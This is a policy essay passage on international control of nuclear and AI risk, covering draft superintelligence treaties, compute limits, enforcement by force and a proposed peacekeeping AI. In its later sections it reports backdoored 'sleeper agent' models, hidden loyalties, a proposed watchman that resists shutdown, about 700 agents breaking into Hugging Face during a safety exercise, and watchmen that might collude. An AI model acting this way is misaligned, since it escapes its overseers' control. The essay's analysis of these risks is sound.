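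Israeli officials still cited the agency's work when they defended the attack, but the board's finding was much narrower than their claims. The board had mainly objected that Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, some of them more than twenty years old. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said days after the attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. A country's breach of an inspection agreement does not give any other state a legal right to bomb that country. Israel instead claimed to be defending itself against an imminent nuclear threat, and many governments and lawyers disputed that claim.

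Iran accused Grossi of preparing the way for the war and accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel. It has not publicly proved the second charge, and Grossi rejects it. His defenders can fairly say that an inspector who finds a breach has to report it, even if someone may misuse the report. If inspectors kept quiet about a breach to prevent a war, nobody could trust them when they reported that a country was complying.

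Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left within days. In August Britain, France and Germany began snapback, a procedure in the 2015 agreement, which restored the old United Nations sanctions at the end of September. The sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no. Snapback is the closest governments have come to Baruch's idea of punishment without a veto. But Russia and China declared the sanctions invalid and said they would not enforce them, which weakened the punishment.

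Some inspectors returned, but Iran kept them away from the bombed sites. In November the board demanded an account of the enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the inspection arrangement it had made with Grossi in September. At the end of 2025 the agency still could not verify where the 440 kilograms were. The attacks had badly damaged Iran's plants, but they had also left the world with little knowledge of the enriched uranium, the material that mattered most.

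Other governments can learn from this that inspections may be followed by bombing, though Iran's critics can reply that it had restricted inspectors and hidden material long before anyone bombed it. A promise not to attack the places that inspectors visit would be a partial remedy. India and Pakistan signed such a promise in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. But each now has nuclear weapons it could use to answer an attack, while a country that has given up such weapons would have to rely on the promise alone.

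## Proposals for an international authority over powerful AI

Some researchers want governments to control superintelligence before anyone builds it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and these researchers fear that it would pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. In one way this is easier than the problem Baruch faced, because no state would have to give up a superintelligence it already owned. But the computers that could train one also run chatbots and medical research, and governments expect each step towards it to bring wealth and military power.

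Some proposals would give the authority only the means to stop others from building the most powerful AI systems, while other proposals would also have it build those systems itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want only to stop people from building superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argued that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an article on the book's website, they urge a worldwide ban and accept that participating countries may have to use military force against a state that keeps trying to build one.

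They expect that most governments would not need to be forced. They argue that a leader who understood the danger would want the ban too, just as North Korea has built nuclear weapons but has not used them. They concede that some state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are far worse. However, many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which is much closer to 5% than to certainty, so a government that believed those experts might still be tempted to gamble.

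### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute, sets out a treaty of this kind in fifteen articles with commentary. A shorter version, which argues for the treaty, appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on AI safety and ethics. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt the development of more capable general AI until people learn how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

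The draft limits how much computation may go into training an AI system, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a system will be able to do. Engineers measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. The times below are for sixteen H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
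|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training first | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

Under the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. This is why states would have to register only groups of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models.

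These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the maximum to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. People could keep using the AI they already had, but companies would have to stop training new models of that size.

The limits would also stop working if training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. After four years, training a system that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 10²², which sixteen unregistered chips could complete in nine days. The draft therefore bans or controls research into more efficient training and faster AI chips, but does not restrict applied work such as drug discovery.

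States would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. They would update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and count even broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitoring would start at the factory, which is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print them.

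At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure the chips' power use, and rerun some of the owner's calculations to check them against the owner's reports. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Hidden sites are a harder problem, especially small ones. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to conceal, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their proposal relies partly on whistleblowers, whom member states would protect from retaliation and offer asylum.

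Under the draft, a member that suspects another of a breach first asks for an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can then order a surprise inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

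The five questions get these answers:

1. Who orders force? Any member can order its own forces to act if there is "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence. The Council can recommend force, but members do not need its permission.
2. Who supplies and pays? Members use their own hackers, aircraft and soldiers. The Council's members pay for the organisation's regular budget.
3. Who decides that someone broke the rules? The United States and China, who must agree. The draft has no court.
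4. What lies outside the body's powers? Members may not use the treaty as a pretext to take territory or resources or to change a government. But the Council can amend any article without the other members' consent.
5. Who can stop it? Either country on the Council can block the Council's decisions. Nobody can stop a member that decides to attack. Any state may leave after a year's notice, but it must first give up its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and members may still attack it if it then tries to build a superintelligence.

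The United States and China would have to obey the same limits on AI training as everyone else. That is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. But a surprise inspection would need both countries' votes, so each could apparently block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

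The United States and China would still have other ways to check on each other, including their own spies and the inspectors who approve large training runs. A smaller member that suspected either of them would have much less to rely on.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would ban training runs above a set size (the suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations) outside the laboratory and require cloud-computing companies to enforce the ban.

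The laboratory might be in a neutral place such as Singapore. It would keep its systems off the internet and divide its work so that few people knew all of it. Scientists could go to prison for leaking secrets and would not be allowed to do similar work after leaving. The staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and make them stronger only after proving them safe. The first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which all members would share. Later systems might automate much of the economy.

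This design concentrates far more power than a ban alone. A small group that captured the body running the ban could switch off its rivals' data centres and ignore its friends', but it would still have to train a superior AI before it could use one, and other states might notice. A group that captured the laboratory would immediately have the world's most capable AI, and the ban would keep everyone else from catching up.

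Clark and Sohn's plan for a United Nations stock of nuclear weapons in a disarmed world had a similar problem. The problem is worse with AI in one respect, because a thief could copy a stolen AI system but not a stolen bomb.

Secrecy would also make the laboratory hard to supervise. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries should take part in the ban but only a few in the most advanced research. This would reduce the risk of theft, but most members would have to trust the others' account of what the laboratory was building. A network of up to ten laboratories would spread control more widely but give thieves more targets.

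One advantage of the laboratory over a plain ban is that it offers states something in return. A government might accept limits on its own companies more readily if it expected a share of new medicines and economic growth. Someone also has to do the research that would make advanced AI safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how to persuade governments to accept the ban.

The two designs might also converge. Scher and colleagues say the conditions for ending their halt could include a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If the same Council ran that project, a body created to stop others from building powerful AI would build the strongest system itself. Some people would go further and let such a system keep the peace.

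### A suspected data centre

Suppose the draft agreement is in force, but a country called Norland has never joined. American satellites photograph unusual cooling equipment at an industrial site there, and the site's electricity use suggests it holds about 8,000 H100 chips. The owner says the site handles computing for banks. If the site were training an AI instead, it would be 500 times as fast as sixteen chips and would reach the treaty's limit in about 35 hours.

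The organisation's technical staff depend mainly on member states for this kind of intelligence, so the United States can shape the case from the beginning. It may withhold the photographs if Norland is an ally or, if Norland is an enemy, hand over the most alarming ones and leave out a report that supports the owner's story. The technical staff have to share everything they learn with the United States and China, but those two governments can choose what to share in return.

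The next step is to find out whether the computers are being used for training above the limits. The draft treats any such unauthorised training as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the judges would not have to determine motives. Because Norland has not agreed to inspections, it can refuse entry. It might offer to admit Indian or Swiss inspectors but no Americans, and Washington could present this as a concession or as proof of guilt.

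If China is Norland's friend, it can stop the Council from finding a violation or calling for sanctions, but not the United States from attacking, because members may use force without the Council's approval. Members are supposed to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in emergencies and when time is short. The attacking state decides whether time is short, and it could easily argue that it is when a site could pass the limit in 35 hours.

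Suppose the United States hacks the site to cut its power, then bombs the building. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members have promised not to retaliate against such a measured action. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but it decides by consensus, and the draft does not require a member with a stake in the case to abstain. The United States could therefore block a finding against itself. If the building turns out to have held only bank records, the treaty gives Norland no court to complain to and no compensation.

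The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but under the Nicaragua judgment even arming a neighbour's rebels is not an armed attack, so it is hard to see how running a computer could be one. Norland never accepted the treaty. The draft's commentary cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents, but the Security Council authorised neither attack.

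Supporters could reply that destroying one building by mistake is far less bad than missing a superintelligence that might kill everyone. This is a powerful argument for acting quickly if the danger is that large and that close. But the limit is deliberately low, so passing it would not normally produce a superintelligence. Norland's site would need nearly five months to perform a hundred times the computation the limit allows. The Council could probably wait a week while neutral experts examine the evidence, and it could require the accusing state to abstain from the vote.

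### Objections and safeguards

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule. One of the two states on the Council has a single ruling party, and the treaty would give both of them more control over researchers and computers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse. In that case, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and one to ten people might control it.

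That is a good reason to prefer their plan to doing nothing if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but it doesn't justify choosing a Council of two states over one of nine. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join the Council, and they chose a small one partly because it can change the rules quickly.

The rivalry between the United States and China would provide some protection, since each would want to stop the other from abusing the treaty. It would protect other countries less, because both founders would benefit if India or Europe stayed behind in AI. Together they could limit the world's production of AI chips and decide who may buy the machines that make them. Roosevelt's four policemen would have shared a similar interest in keeping all other countries disarmed.

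Enforcing the research ban requires surveillance of people as well as machines. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. A researcher's own government may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct by foreigners. This supervision does not protect a researcher who mainly fears that government, although the offer of asylum might help if she had evidence of a violation.

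Military and intelligence data centres might get less intrusive inspections, to keep their secrets from foreigners. The United States and China would probably benefit most from this exception because they have so many of these sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that the exception could look unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

The agreement also has to let the mandate change, because a fixed limit would soon be out of date. The head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This is a sensible safeguard against an overzealous official, though not against a Council that wants more power. All members may attend a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working, but only the Council can amend it.

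The strongest pressure to expand the authority's powers would come from technical progress. If the research ban failed, home computers might eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers, which they give as a reason to restrict research early. But a government that had already accepted a 10% risk of extinction as grounds for bombing a data centre might decide to monitor them anyway.

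It may also already be too late for the plan. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have become much more capable since then. If an existing model can do AI research, inspectors also have to monitor how people use it, which is harder and more intrusive.

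### Deterrence without an authority

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs an American research centre on AI safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time led a company that supplied data for training AI. They expected that if one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with spying and covert hacking, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. They expected no state to try, since every state would know this. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

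Because this system would have no international body, governments would not have to trust one and nobody could take control of one. It would also suit states that would never let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. But only states with good spies and powerful weapons could take part, so most countries would be no safer from domination than before.

It could also be unstable. In the Cold War each side could tell whether a nuclear missile had struck it. A state that fears a rival's AI, however, has to attack before the system is finished, based on guesses about a project it cannot see. The rival would have good reason to bury or scatter its data centres. If both states had nuclear weapons, a strike on a data centre could start the kind of war that a world police force is meant to prevent.

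The draft agreement depends on the same threat, and its commentary describes deterrence as central to making it work. The agreement adds agreed limits, inspectors and a warning procedure, which should make mistakes less likely and would be useful even to governments that expect to rely on threats in the end.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

Nobody has created an international body with the power to stop an AI project. The United States and China, whose cooperation the draft agreement needs most, have so far only held talks.

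The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegates dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

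The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into computer systems, alarmed both governments. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

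VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggests how the channel might be used. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought agents breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to send a warning. But he noted that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would have to agree on which ones were serious enough. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

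In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the AI dialogue between the United States and China had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would not give either country the right to test the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans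 in charge of military AI*). Xi did say publicly that the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to a report from China's state news agency carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Three days before that meeting, the American government restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China objected. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with this view is unlikely to accept a limit that would stop its own laboratories from advancing and let China catch up.

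The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In August 2025, the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of forty experts and a regular dialogue on AI between governments. The panel can assess research and governments can use the dialogue to compare policies, but neither can inspect a data centre or order a company to stop.

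Some leaders of AI companies have asked for more. "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and worldwide cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who see a model during its development could learn much more than anyone could from satellite images. But these are voluntary promises by two American companies, and no treaty stops either from withdrawing them.

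On November 22, Alexandr Wang, who had helped propose deterrence by sabotage and was by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that AI researchers would have to change their current approach. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

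Scher and colleagues expected governments to move slowly, so they also described how a treaty might develop in stages. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials and give each other advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits and inspections. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions are early steps in that sequence. Neither government has publicly agreed to notify the other before training a large model.

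## An AI system as keeper of the peace

In July 2025 Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), proposed a superintelligence whose job would be limited to maintaining world peace. His essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, suggests that the United States and China might build it together under a treaty instead of racing to build their own. He wrote the essay after a week at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, but Forethought did not endorse the plan.

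The draft agreement to halt superintelligence assumes that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. Neyman assumes that researchers have basically solved this problem, but still expects a dangerous period. If many people had powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only one state had it, a rival might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a decisive advantage.

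### A minimal state for the whole world

The term "night-watchman state" comes from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked why there should be a state at all. He imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate a territory and stops people from enforcing justice privately in ways it considers too risky. It thus becomes a state without anyone having planned it. This state protects its citizens against violence, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts, according to a passage quoted by Essential Scholars (2023). Nozick considered any larger state illegitimate, according to *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

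Nozick argued that a state may use force on people who haven't consented only to uphold moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. Stopping an invasion easily passes this test, since any country may help to defend a neighbour. Stopping a country from training an AI that has hurt nobody is harder to justify. Nozick thought that people who ban a merely risky activity must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Neyman's system would offer something similar, because it would keep improving itself and could then safely let others build stronger AI too.

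Anarchists object that a monopoly leaves people without recourse if their protector violates their rights. The objection is more serious for a world watchman, because people can sometimes leave a bad state but could not leave this system's territory.

Neyman gives the example of a Russian army preparing to invade Poland. The system would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the system would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The system would also stop genocides and large terrorist attacks, but leave ordinary murders to national police. It would block or audit the training of rival superintelligences and resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. The founding powers might supply the system's first forces, and it could later earn resources in the world economy.

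### Writing the rules

Neyman wants the major powers to negotiate a written specification of the system's duties. They would then watch its training closely enough to be confident that the system followed the specification and that nobody had inserted a secret way to control it. He thinks it is realistic to expect a process about half as good, one that leaves the powers mostly but not entirely trusting the result.

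One commenter on the essay asked why people who could align a superintelligence would build it only to keep the peace, when they could build one to make everybody flourish. One reason is that governments disagree about what flourishing is, but most of them don't want to be invaded. Neyman compares the negotiation to the drafting of the American constitution, when the states compromised over slavery and representation because each wanted a union. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, since enslaved people had no part in that compromise and a civil war followed.

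No specification could cover every case, so someone would have to interpret it. Neyman suggests a panel of people, of AI systems, or of people with AI assistance. The watchman could instead simulate a panel and do what its members would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength.

A simulated panel could rule within seconds, and the real members could later check a sample of its decisions. Setting the terms of a bargain in proportion to each side's strength is a much worse idea. Carr complained that international law reflects the interests of the dominant states, and this rule would make the system favour them on purpose.

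### What a machine could fix

If the system worked as intended, it would solve the problem of soldiers who are loyal to their own countries. No government could recall the watchman's drones the way Mussolini could have recalled his men from the Saar. But the watchman would still need data centres, power stations and factories, which would have to be in some country. Clark and Sohn feared that a host country would seize the bases of their world force. A superintelligence could probably defend its own bases, but the host country would then have a foreign army on its soil that it could not expel.

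An AI system would also have no general who could make himself ruler. Marshall pointed out that commanders can lose power when their soldiers stop obeying them. This protects everyone else, because a tyrant needs thousands of people to cooperate. Machines that always obey would remove that protection if the wrong person gained control of them.

An AI judge might be less biased than the human judges Posner and de Figueiredo studied, who nearly always voted for their own state. Testers could give the system the same dispute many times with the countries' names swapped and see whether its verdict changed, which nobody can do with a human judge. The test would work less well on famous disputes that the system could recognise from the facts.

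AI might also help with the problem of inspectors learning too much, as they did in Iraq. Another commenter suggested that an AI investigator could search very widely for weapons of mass destruction, report only on those, and then have its memory of everything else erased. The inspected country would need proof that no copy survived, or it would have as much reason to fear spying as Iraq had.

A sceptical commenter noted that impartial judges have always been available, but powerful states have rarely deferred to them. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case and vetoed enforcement of the judgment, and a fairer judge would probably not have persuaded it to comply. The watchman would have more success mainly because it could overpower a state that ignored it.

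In the simplest version of the plan, one AI system would investigate a dispute, judge it and use force to carry out its judgment. Even medieval dioceses kept judging separate from enforcement. A perfectly aligned system might not need this separation, but the separation would be the main safeguard if alignment were imperfect.

### Secret loyalties

The powers might build a system that appears to follow the agreed rules but secretly serves one power or a few people in a company. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this danger in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. A coup normally requires the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI could do their work instead. Someone who helped train a military AI could give it a hidden loyalty, which the system could then pass on to later systems it helped build. Neyman's watchman would be especially vulnerable to this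 because it is supposed to design its successors.

Experiments suggest that such loyalties would be hard to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective that their colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed.

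China and the United States would therefore both need deep access to the AI system before switching it on. But an engineer who can inspect every part of a superintelligence has most of what is needed to copy it. Thorough inspection would have given away secrets under the Baruch Plan too. The two governments might reduce the risk by inspecting the system at a guarded site under joint control. Even so, each would have a strong reason to smuggle out a copy before the system could forbid rivals.

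Another commenter warned that a single state or company with a temporary lead might also launch a watchman without asking anyone. The watchman would then be captured from the beginning, as with Roosevelt's four policemen, but by one party instead of four.

### Taiwan and the power to amend

Neyman would like the system to protect Taiwan from a Chinese invasion, but he accepts that China may refuse to join without an explicit exemption. Such an exemption might leave Taiwan worse off than it is today, when China has to consider that the United States might fight for the island. A watchman that prevented all other attacks might treat an American strike on the invasion fleet as an attack on China and stop it. If the exemption also covered Taiwan's defenders, the system would allow a war between the two strongest countries in the place where one is perhaps most likely.

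The United Nations veto at least leaves a victim's allies free to help. Once China had an exemption, other governments would ask for their own. Russia might want one for Ukraine, and India and Pakistan would each want one for Kashmir. Each request might look like a small concession to win a nuclear power's agreement, but together the exemptions could cover most of the wars that people fear.

It can also be unclear what an exemption covers. A commenter asked what the system should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Beijing would call this law enforcement within its own country. The system's rules would have to specify whose territory Taiwan is, a question that governments have left ambiguous for decades, partly to avoid a war.

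Neyman thinks that changing the watchman's duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the major powers. He would not name those powers in the rules, because the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years. Rose Hadshar compared rules that named them to an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican.

A formula could replace the names but would create its own problems. If the rule required the consent of every state that produces at least a tenth of the world's output, only the United States and China would qualify at current exchange rates. India, which has more people than either, would have no say. A declining power would also want to change the rules in its favour before it fell below the threshold.

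Any consensus rule gives each major power a veto over retiring the watchman. If the watchman favoured one power, that power could keep it running, much as America could have vetoed an end to the Korean operation. The Security Council avoided this problem in Gaza by letting the force's mandate expire unless renewed. But if the watchman's mandate had an expiry date, any major power could end the peace by refusing to renew it, and a state that expected to win the resulting AI race might do so. It seems better to make the watchman hard to retire, but only if it is extremely trustworthy.

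### Whether the duties stay narrow

The watchman is supposed to have a small job, but Neyman also wants it to block premature claims to space, keep AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and prevent extortion between governments. These duties require very different amounts of monitoring and judgment.

| Duty | What the system has to watch | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop invasions | Armies near borders | Whether troops have crossed, or are about to |
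| Stop genocide and mass-casualty attacks | Governments' treatment of their own people, and laboratories | Whether killing is organised, and what a scientist intends |
| Prevent rival systems | AI chips and research | What an unfinished system will be able to do |
| Stop premature claims to space | Launches and treaties | Who may speak for future generations |
| Prevent permanent dictatorship | Domestic politics | Whether people can still replace their government |
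| Stop extortion | Negotiations between governments | Which threats are unfair |

The duty to stop invasions fits the narrow task of preventing interstate violence. The duty to prevent genocide raises the problem seen in Libya, where an intervention to protect people from their government helped overthrow it. The duty to prevent a permanent dictatorship is broader still, since it could justify acting against a government that has neither attacked a neighbour nor massacred its own citizens.

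Extortion may be the hardest to define. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries accept a deal. Most people would call that underhanded. But governments also threaten to impose tariffs, withdraw aid or close a market, and a commenter replied that most negotiation uses such leverage. A watchman that judged every threat like these would supervise much of diplomacy.

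The temptation to add this duty comes partly from the ban on war. One commenter observed that war is the last resort behind today's geopolitics, so if it becomes impossible, a great deal depends on what replaces it. On Earth, the default without a deal could be that everyone keeps what they have. A state that held a disputed province could then refuse ever to discuss it, as Romania could have done under Davies's police force. Its rival would probably turn to economic pressure or propaganda, and victims of the pressure would ask the watchman to forbid that too.

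This alternative doesn't work for space, where nobody owns anything yet. A power with many rockets would prefer that whoever arrives first keeps what it finds, while others would prefer equal shares. As the commenter pointed out, a power might reject the whole plan if the default left it worse off than a world without a watchman. The founders might have to agree on how to divide up space before they could agree to stop invasions.

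Neyman wants to put such questions off until people are wiser. He imagines England in 1700 trading parts of Canada for the whole galaxy beyond Earth, and thinks nobody should honour that treaty now, because its signatories did not understand what they were giving up and could not speak for later generations. A critic answered that the world would ignore the treaty, as most countries ignored Spain and Portugal's agreement to divide the New World. But newcomers could ignore Spain's claims because they had ships and guns. If an AI system prevents anyone from seizing what another state holds, bad bargains may last much longer, so Neyman has a good reason to delay making them.

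He hopes that a watchman with limited duties would lock in very little. Countries could still form a world government voluntarily, for example. Several commenters thought that handing the monopoly on force to one machine would be the largest lock-in. They are right in one respect, because people could return to a world without it only if the major powers agreed. The plan may still lock in less than an AI race that one government wins.

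### Watching individuals and other stars

Stopping terrorists involves much closer surveillance than stopping armies. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for accepting such surveillance. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and civilisation could not survive if each of them destroyed a city. The police would therefore have to stop them before they attacked.

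Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventive policing, global governance or both. He considers this an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. Every country would have to take part, since one unwatched laboratory could release a virus that kills billions.

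If Bostrom is right, a body that only prevents attacks by states would leave out a danger as great as war. But adding this task would turn a force that polices governments into one that polices everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress permanently, and he gives no overall verdict. He also limits the argument to acts that a very large majority strongly rejects, and suggests building the surveillance system in advance but using little of it until an emergency. But a government would find it hard to leave such a powerful system mostly unused, because there would always be lesser crimes it might help solve.

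Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to other stars. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry its own superintelligent watchman, because a distant capital might need millions of years to learn that one colony had conquered another. The watchman would stop colonists from seizing others' resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale, or triggering a physical catastrophe that might destroy the universe. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it.

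Even here the duties grow quickly, since the watchmen could also enforce contracts between stars, adopt new prohibitions that people voted for, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. If the watchmen were identical, one bug would put every colony at risk, but using several designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the watchman would enforce only a narrow code, and it thinks no current government should have such power. Neyman's system on Earth should meet the same condition, and would have to do so much sooner.

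### Several watchmen

Neyman suggests several changes for a world with less trust. One is to divide the work, so that one system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision follows the rules, and a third carries it out. This would restore the separation between judge and police. Different systems could also handle different dangers, such as engineered viruses and unsafe AI.

Alternatively, a Chinese system could oversee the United States and its allies while an American system oversaw everyone else. Each country would trust at least one of the two. But if China moved against Taiwan, the American system would try to stop it, and the Chinese system might try to stop the American one. The conflict between the two governments would continue through machines that act much faster than diplomats. Smaller countries would also be supervised by one great power or the other without having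 chosen it.

A commenter proposed giving watchmen separate territories, so that people could move to the one they preferred. This would protect against a single tyrant, but a watchman that allowed reckless AI research in its territory could endanger all the others.

Neyman also considers a watchman that relies on diplomacy because governments refuse to give it weapons. It would threaten nobody directly and could still find compromises that human mediators had missed. But an invader could ignore its advice, as Japan ignored the Lytton report.

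### The alignment assumption in 2026

An AI system that keeps the peace has to stay within its authorised scope. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents failed to do so when they broke into Hugging Face during what was meant to be a safety exercise. This suggests that Neyman's assumption about alignment did not yet hold in 2026, although one incident doesn't show that alignment is impossible, and he describes a future in which researchers have made much more progress. If AI develops as suddenly as he expects, people may have only a year or two to make the assumption true and convince rival governments that it is.

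So many agents took part in one break-in that it also weakens the case for several watchmen, because systems meant to check each other could cooperate instead. Designers could make this less likely by using systems from different companies, trained on different data with different methods. Three copies of one model in different roles would offer much less protection.

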